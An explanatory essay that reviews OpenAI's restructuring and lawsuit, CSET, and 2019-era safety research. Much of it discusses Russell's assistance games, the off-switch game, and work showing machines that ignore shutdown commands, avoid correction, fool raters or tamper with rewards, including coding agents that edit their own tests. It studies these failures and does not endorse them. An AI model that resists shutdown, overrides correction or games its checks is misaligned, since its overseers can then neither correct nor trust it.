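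| | Structure from 2019 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit's control | Management of the company | None | Appoints directors; approves safety and security decisions |
| Profits above the caps | Go to the nonprofit | No caps | No caps |
| Nonprofit's shareholding | About 2% | Roughly 9–19% | 26%, with a right to more |
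| AGI, once built | Nonprofit governs it | No such right | No such right |

The nonprofit's strongest surviving power is its Safety and Security Committee's ability to stop OpenAI from releasing a model, even one that passes the company's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair cannot also sit on the company's board. Only the nonprofit can appoint the company's directors, but other shareholders can remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote.

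Not For Private Gain judged this a substantial improvement on the first plan but a significant downgrade from the old structure. Its main worry was that all but one of the directors sat on both boards, though the number of exceptions would rise to at least two within a year. Directors who appoint themselves to the company's board are unlikely to dismiss themselves for neglecting the mission. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen went further, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The board did try to do so in 2023, which partly contradicts him, but its defeat supports his wider point.

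Bret Taylor, who chairs the board, presented the change as a gain for the public. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) said the nonprofit's shares, worth about $130 billion, made it one of the best-resourced charities ever. Whether the public gained depends on how much money OpenAI eventually makes. Suppose the capped investors and employees could have claimed a total of $1 trillion. Under the caps, the nonprofit would have received almost nothing until OpenAI had paid out that much, and everything after that. Now it gets 26% from the start. Ignoring the small shareholding it had before and its right to more shares now, the nonprofit would get the same amount under either arrangement if OpenAI paid out about $1.35 trillion in total. If the total were $10 trillion, it would get $9 trillion with the caps and $2.6 trillion without them. The public is therefore better off now if OpenAI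 is merely a very successful company, but much worse off if it makes the extremely large profits for which it designed the caps.

OpenAI has not disclosed how much the nonprofit's right to more shares narrows the gap. The right takes effect only if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warned that this condition could give the nonprofit a reason to prefer speed to caution, including when its committee decides on releases.

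The restructure left Microsoft with 27% of the company, worth around $135 billion, and access to OpenAI's technology until 2032, according to Fortune (2025). That access now covers AGI, which the earlier terms excluded. Under those terms, OpenAI could have ended Microsoft's access by declaring that it had built AGI. An independent panel must now verify any such declaration, but Transformer noted in *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* that nobody had explained how the panel would work or what definition of AGI it would use.

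### The lawsuit and the planned share sale

Musk had sued to undo the conversion and remove Altman. On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, a jury in Oakland found that he had sued too late (Fortune, 2026), and the judge dismissed his claims. The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its obligations as a charity.

The argument about timing centered on the profit caps. Musk said that the breach was complete, or at least visible to him, only in 2023, when Microsoft invested another $10 billion and OpenAI removed the caps. OpenAI answered that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that the for-profit company had existed since 2019, according to the Daily Journal. Musk's date for the end of the caps is hard to reconcile with the reports of a 20% yearly rise in them, and OpenAI has published too little about its contracts to settle the matter. Musk called the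 verdict a "calendar technicality" and pledged to appeal, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported.

In June 2026 OpenAI filed confidentially for an initial public offering. O'Brien described the company as "technically under the control of a nonprofit". In July the Chinese finance site 中财网 (2026), in *OpenAI IPO治理风险巨大 投资者警惕非营利控制*, reported that a coalition of more than 50 nonprofits had asked the American securities regulator to make OpenAI fully disclose the risks of this arrangement. In 2019 critics had feared that investors would override OpenAI's mission. The same conflict now also raises concerns on behalf of investors, because the charity that controls the company has a duty to put the mission before their returns.

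### The Center for Security and Emerging Technology

MIRI's March newsletter also reported that the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, had given $55 million, more than it had ever put into a single grant, to set up the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington, was meant to advise governments, with an early focus on "the intersection of security and artificial intelligence". The grant was nearly sixty times what MIRI had raised in its December fundraiser.

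CSET's founding director was Jason Matheny, who had run IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services. He left for the White House in 2021 and became head of the RAND Corporation, a much larger research institute, in 2022. Saif Khan, a CSET researcher, argued early on for limiting sales of chipmaking equipment to China. The United States imposed broad controls on such equipment in October 2022, by which time Khan was working in government. This is good evidence that CSET's people had access to policymakers, but weaker evidence that CSET changed the policy, since officials had their own reasons for wanting controls.

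CSET started with one very large donor, Open Philanthropy, which left it open to the charge that it would share that donor's priorities. Open Philanthropy had a particular view of AI and was close to OpenAI, one of the companies CSET would study. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, sat on OpenAI's board when CSET and OpenAI's capped-profit company began in 2019.

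In May 2019 MIRI linked to a piece on China by Helen Toner, an early member of CSET's staff. She joined OpenAI's board in 2021. In October 2023 she co-wrote a CSET paper that compared OpenAI's release of ChatGPT unfavourably with the restraint of its rival Anthropic, and Altman complained to her about it. In November she voted to dismiss him. At least in this case, CSET's connection to OpenAI did not stop its researchers from criticising the company. Toner became CSET's interim executive director in 2025.

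### Whether private laboratories should lead

In June 2019 MIRI quoted Jade Leung of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, who argued that governments were "ill-equipped to lead" while rules for AI were first taking shape, and that private laboratories were in the best position to do so. Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield addressed the main difficulty with this idea in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, a paper OpenAI published that summer. They argued that competition could lead companies to invest too little in safety, even if all of them would prefer a more careful industry, and looked for ways to make cooperation easier, such as joint research and more openness to outside oversight. In August MIRI listed the paper in the same entry as Microsoft's investment, which would help OpenAI compete.

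Leung was largely right about the order of events. For more than six years after OpenAI announced its new company, American developers worked mainly under their own rules, including the staged release of GPT-2. California's SB 53 took effect only in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027. Both laws require large developers to publish safety frameworks (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026), which leading laboratories had been doing voluntarily since 2023.

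The claim that laboratories were best placed to lead looks weaker after OpenAI's restructuring. In 2019 OpenAI promised to cap profits and put its mission first in every decision, but it proposed dropping both commitments when it needed more capital. Two state officials used charity law much older than AI to preserve part of the commitment to the mission. They had this power only because OpenAI had started as a charity, and would not have had it over Google or Microsoft.

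The new laws apply regardless of a company's origins. California protects whistleblowers and requires companies to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's act requires reports within 72 hours and covers large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A first violation there can cost up to $1 million, a very small sum for a company worth $852 billion.

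## Human Compatible and other safety proposals of 2019

In *Human Compatible*, which went on sale on 8 October 2019, Stuart Russell proposed a way to build machines that people can correct. He wanted to rebuild AI around machines that are "inherently uncertain about the human preferences they are required to satisfy", according to CHAI's *Human Compatible Out In Stores* (2019).

### Russell's argument

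Russell starts from what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine a definite objective and the machine counts as intelligent to the extent that its actions achieve it. In reinforcement learning the objective is to maximise a reward, in statistics to minimise an error, and in control engineering to minimise a cost function.

People are bad at writing down everything they care about. King Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and forgot to exclude his food and his daughter. Russell's modern example is the software that chooses what people see on social media. It maximises clicks, and it can get more by changing users so that their clicks are easier to predict. He argued that this pushes people towards political extremes.

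Someone can unplug a weak machine that has the wrong objective, but a capable machine has a reason to prevent this. Almost any objective is harder to achieve after a shutdown (as Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead"), so the machine has this reason even if nobody gave it a wish to survive.

He proposed three principles in place of the standard model:

1. The machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences as fully as it can.
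2. At the start, it is unsure what those preferences are.
3. What people do is its ultimate source of information about them.

Under these principles, a machine that may have misunderstood its task has reason to ask questions and to treat a person's attempt to switch it off as evidence about what that person wants.

The third principle is the hardest to apply, because behaviour is only loosely connected to preferences. Rohin Shah noted in his review that he was writing a summary but had never considered becoming a fireman, so his choice was little evidence of which he would prefer. People's preferences also change, and different people's preferences conflict. If Harriet is running late for a meeting with Ivan, a machine that served only her might arrange for Ivan to be even later. A machine that weighed everyone's welfare equally might leave for Somalia to help people in greater need, so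 nobody would buy it. Russell did not claim to have solved these problems.

### The reviews

In November MIRI recommended Shah's review for placing Russell's views within the wider field. It also reprinted a passage in which Russell says that if the task were to control a finished, highly intelligent machine, "we would be toast". He meant this as encouragement, since people can still choose the design. He dismissed methods, such as simulated evolution, that guarantee nobody will understand the result. Developers only partly understand today's language models, which makes them closer to the black box he feared than to the design he wanted.

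Shah agreed with replacing the standard model but wrote mostly about his disagreements. Russell expected AI to need several conceptual breakthroughs, such as in language and common sense, while Shah thought that learning alone might be enough. Shah also warned that a trained system may end up pursuing something other than its training objective. Choosing a better objective does not solve this problem, which is known as inner alignment. Both of Shah's points have aged well. In his Overcoming Bias review, *Russell's Human Compatible*, Robin Hanson quotes Russell's timeline for superintelligent AI as "say eighty years", which now looks far too long.

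Scott Alexander reviewed *Human Compatible* on Slate Star Codex in January 2020, and MIRI linked to the review the next month. Alexander valued the book partly as an "artifact", proof that top scientists now thought AI safety was worth writing books about. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had filled that role since 2014, but Bostrom is a philosopher. Alexander was amused that Russell's usual example of a superintelligent system was Robbie, a robot butler that shops and books appointments for Harriet. He still thought Russell reached some of the same extreme questions as Bostrom, and he expected Bostrom's readers to find the chapters on Russell's new design the most exciting.

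### The off-switch game

Russell's group at Berkeley expressed the three principles mathematically as an assistance game. A person and a machine act in the same world and receive the same reward, R(s, a, b; θ), where s is the state of the world, a and b are their actions, and θ stands for what the person wants. Only the person knows θ. The machine starts with a probability for each possible θ, revises those probabilities as it watches the person, and chooses the actions it expects to earn the most reward over time. The machine gains nothing by deceiving the person to win approval, because the reward depends on θ.

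*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduced this to a single decision. The machine can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person allow it or press the switch. Suppose the machine assigns a probability of 0.6 to the action being worth +40 to the person and 0.4 to it being worth −60.

| Machine's choice | If the action is good | If the action is bad | Expected value |
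|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +40 | −60 | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to an unerring person | +40 | 0 | 24 |

Deferring is best because the person blocks the action only when it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved a general version of this result. If the person never errs, the advantage of deferring over the next best choice is the smaller of two amounts: the probability that the action is good times its average benefit, and the probability that it is bad times its average harm. In this example both are 24. The advantage is positive whenever the machine assigns some probability to both cases, even if it is nearly sure of one.

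The proof holds only if the person's choice carries information. If lightning tripped the switch at random, waiting would give a mixture of acting and shutting down, which can't beat the better of the two.

People also make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, deferring is worth 0.6 × 40 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 60 × e, which simplifies to 24(1 − 2e). This is 19.2 at e = 0.1 and zero at e = 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch, because the car has good information about what it should do and the toddler does not.

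They also warned against making a machine as uncertain as possible, because it would accept correction readily but be poor at judging which actions were worth proposing.

### The deference objection

The machine defers because it is uncertain, and it will become less uncertain as it learns. Suppose that after watching the person, it assigns a 0.99 probability to the action being good, and that the person still errs one time in ten. Acting at once is now worth 0.99 × 40 − 0.01 × 60 = 39.0, while deferring is worth 35.58, so the machine acts without asking. With this person, it stops deferring once its confidence passes about 93%.

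The person should want this if the machine's beliefs are accurate, since asking would lower the average payoff by 3.42. But the machine may be confident and wrong. If the true probability is still 0.6, acting is worth nothing and deferring would have been worth 19.2, and the machine cannot detect this from its own calculation.

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, a paper that MIRI supported, Carey (2017) showed how an ordinary programming error could cause this. In his example, there is a 10% chance that the machine's reward formula has a plus sign where it needs a minus. In half of those cases, the machine calculates a reward of 54 for a plan that is actually worth −50 to the person. The person can give a shutdown command, but the faulty machine ignores it because it calculates that continuing is certain to be better. The most the person can gain is 2, so a 5% chance of losing 50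 makes the game's expected value negative whatever the person does.

Carey then forced the machine to obey the command, which raised the game's value to 0.9. But when he gave the machine a way to avoid the situation in which the command worked, the faulty version used it. He concluded that a shutdown button should depend on one small, carefully checked component, because the button is meant to work when everything else has failed.

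Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection, in Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, does not depend on a programming error. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), also by Alexander, explains it with an example. A machine thinks that people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer reaches for the off switch. The machine concludes that blue paperclips are wrong, but it can't tell which of the other two is right. Letting people take over looks better than guessing, but avoiding the shutdown, finding out which of the two people want, and then making that looks better still. If people really want something other than these three, the outcome is terrible and nobody can stop it.

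Convincing the machine that it can never learn the right goal would not help. It defers only if it believes people's behaviour reflects that goal, in which case it can learn the goal by watching them.

Russell replied to Alexander that the example gives the true human goal a probability of zero, which a designer should never do. He added that if the machine learned a goal close enough to give people 99.9% of what they could have had, they would still probably be far better off than without the machine. Yudkowsky answered that the problem arises once the machine calculates that more evidence isn't worth gathering, even if it is still uncertain. He expected any learning rule that people know how to write to end up far from human values.

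Russell's 99.9% argument holds if learning ends close to the right goal, but that is the point in dispute. Shah thought Carey's and Yudkowsky's objections were worrying only if designers can't give the machine reasonable starting beliefs, which he considered a strong claim. *Human Compatible* suggests starting with simple hypotheses about what people want and adding more complex ones when the simple ones fail. Shah thought this could work in principle but might take too much computing, and he was unsure how it would handle changing preferences.

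More recent work has found problems even when the machine has the right starting beliefs. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), which Russell co-authored, considers a person and a machine who each know something the other doesn't. In one example, the person knows which version of an operating system a computer runs, and the machine knows which version some file-deleting code suits. Code meant for the new system crashes the old one, but code meant for the old system does little harm on the new one. If the machine always asks before running the code, the best average result is 1. If it runs old-system code immediately and asks only about new-system code, the average rises to 1.75. An ideal assistant therefore sometimes bypasses the off switch, and giving the person more information can make the assistant defer less.

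Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, showed that a small chance of misunderstanding can remove the incentive to ask. In one version of Russell's hotel example, a digital assistant is 90% sure that its owner, Alice, wants an expensive room. Booking it outright is worth 40 and asking her first is worth 40.5. A chance of just over 1% that the assistant mishears her answer would make it book without asking.

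### Assistance games in 2025 and 2026

For years researchers could solve only tiny assistance games, with about ten possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025, again with Russell) introduced one with more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible goals. In it, a person builds a house in the block-building game Minecraft, and the assistant helps without seeing the plan. A standard reinforcement learning method learned to do almost nothing, because most of its early guesses were wrong and lowered its score. The AssistanceZero method instead trains a network to predict both the plan and the person's next move, then searches through possible futures as a chess program does.

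In simulation, the assistant built about a quarter of each house and cut the simulated person's actions from 245 to 179. Real players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. It also learned from corrections. When a player broke one block of a wall that was too tall, the assistant removed the others. These results are good evidence that uncertainty about the goal makes an assistant more useful. They are less informative about shutdown, since the assistant had no off switch to protect and each plan stayed fixed.

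In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) found that a robot can be impossible to correct in a much simpler building task. The person wants one of two shapes, and the robot starts 70% sure of the wrong one. The person's only sensible move towards the right shape is to place a block to the side, but that is also one of two equally good moves towards the wrong shape. After seeing it, the robot is still about 54% sure of the wrong shape and builds it, and no other move by the person helps.

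To fix this, they have the robot assume that the person chooses moves partly to inform it. A sideways block then settles the question immediately. They proved that this works in games where every goal can have its own clear signal. Most real requests are messier, but the result shows that a robot's theory of how people communicate can matter as much as how uncertain the robot is.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues including Russell (2026), gave the first efficient methods with a guarantee for games that a person and a machine play repeatedly. Over many rounds, the two earn at least about 63% of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. The paper also proves that no efficient method can guarantee more, under a standard assumption about hard computing problems. The person's preferences may change between rounds,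 which partly meets Shah's concern, but they may not change in response to what the machine does. Russell's complaint about social media was about that kind of change.

None of this work used a language model as the assistant. Alexander saw that this would be difficult because developers adjust such models until the output scores well, and that process has no obvious place to insert doubt about human preferences. Training on text teaches a model a great deal about what people want, as Russell's third principle requires. But training on human feedback then rewards answers that people rate highly, and Laidlaw and colleagues point out that this encourages a model to fool its raters and discourages it from asking what they meant.

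They suggest training a model through whole conversations with a simulated user. The model would not know the user's task at first, and another language model would judge whether it completed the task. This would probably lead the model to ask more clarifying questions. It would also make the judge's verdict a fixed objective, so an error in the judge could do the same damage as Carey's misplaced sign.

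### Drexler's bounded services

In February MIRI had listed *Reframing Superintelligence*, by Eric Drexler of Oxford, which rejects Russell's starting picture of a single capable agent. Drexler expected advanced AI to arrive as a large collection of services, each doing a limited task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, with limited time and resources. Some services would develop new ones, so AI could speed up its own progress without any one system rewriting itself. Together the services could do anything a general agent could, but none would need long-term goals of its own, so none would have much reason to resist being switched off. People could also use these services to help control a general agent if someone built one later.

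Richard Ngo took the idea seriously but doubted that separate services could compete with one general agent. Shah thought services would probably come first and expected people to build general agents eventually. Russell was also sceptical of keeping AI as a mere tool and explained why in an interview with the Future of Life Institute (2019).

Ngo's doubt has held up better than Drexler's forecast. The same general model usually does the translating, the programming and the planning, even though companies sell AI by the task and developers often divide a job among several agents with their own budgets and time limits. The limits Drexler wanted now mostly come from how people deploy a model, and they are easier to remove than limits on what it can do. His proposal is still useful as advice on deployment, because an agent with a short task and few permissions has less opportunity to cause harm.

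### DeepMind on reward tampering

In September MIRI linked to *Designing Agent Incentives to Avoid Reward Tampering*, by Ramana Kumar, Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter of DeepMind, who wanted to stop a machine from interfering with the process that rewards it. Suppose a robot earns one point for every diamond it delivers, and can reach a control that would make every rock worth ten points. If it chooses the plan that earns the most points, it will use the control and collect rocks.

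In one of the DeepMind mechanisms, the robot judges every imagined future by its current reward function. That function assigns no value to rocks, so a future full of rocks scores zero and the robot has no reason to touch the control.

This creates a new problem when people want to change the reward themselves. If the robot's owners decide that they need rocks after all, it can foresee that the change would make it stop collecting diamonds. That is bad by its present standard, so it has a reason to stop the owners. The researchers proposed making the robot plan as though its present reward function would never change, which leaves it no reason to cause a change or prevent one. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) had called this approach "ignorance" and listed both it and Russell's use of uncertainty as ways to stop machines from resisting shutdown.

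The mechanism does not help if diamonds were the wrong thing to reward, which is the problem assistance games are meant to solve. It also requires a machine that plans by applying an explicit reward function to possible futures, and today's language models generally do not work this way. Developers calculate the reward outside the model during training, and the model keeps whatever habits were rewarded, so nobody can simply specify which reward function it should use.

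The underlying problem still applies to these models. A programming agent that edits the tests it is supposed to pass is tampering with its reward, much as the robot does when it makes rocks valuable. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest scoring such agents partly on tests the user cannot see, which rewards them for fixing bugs the user would miss. This works only if the agent can't access the hidden tests either.
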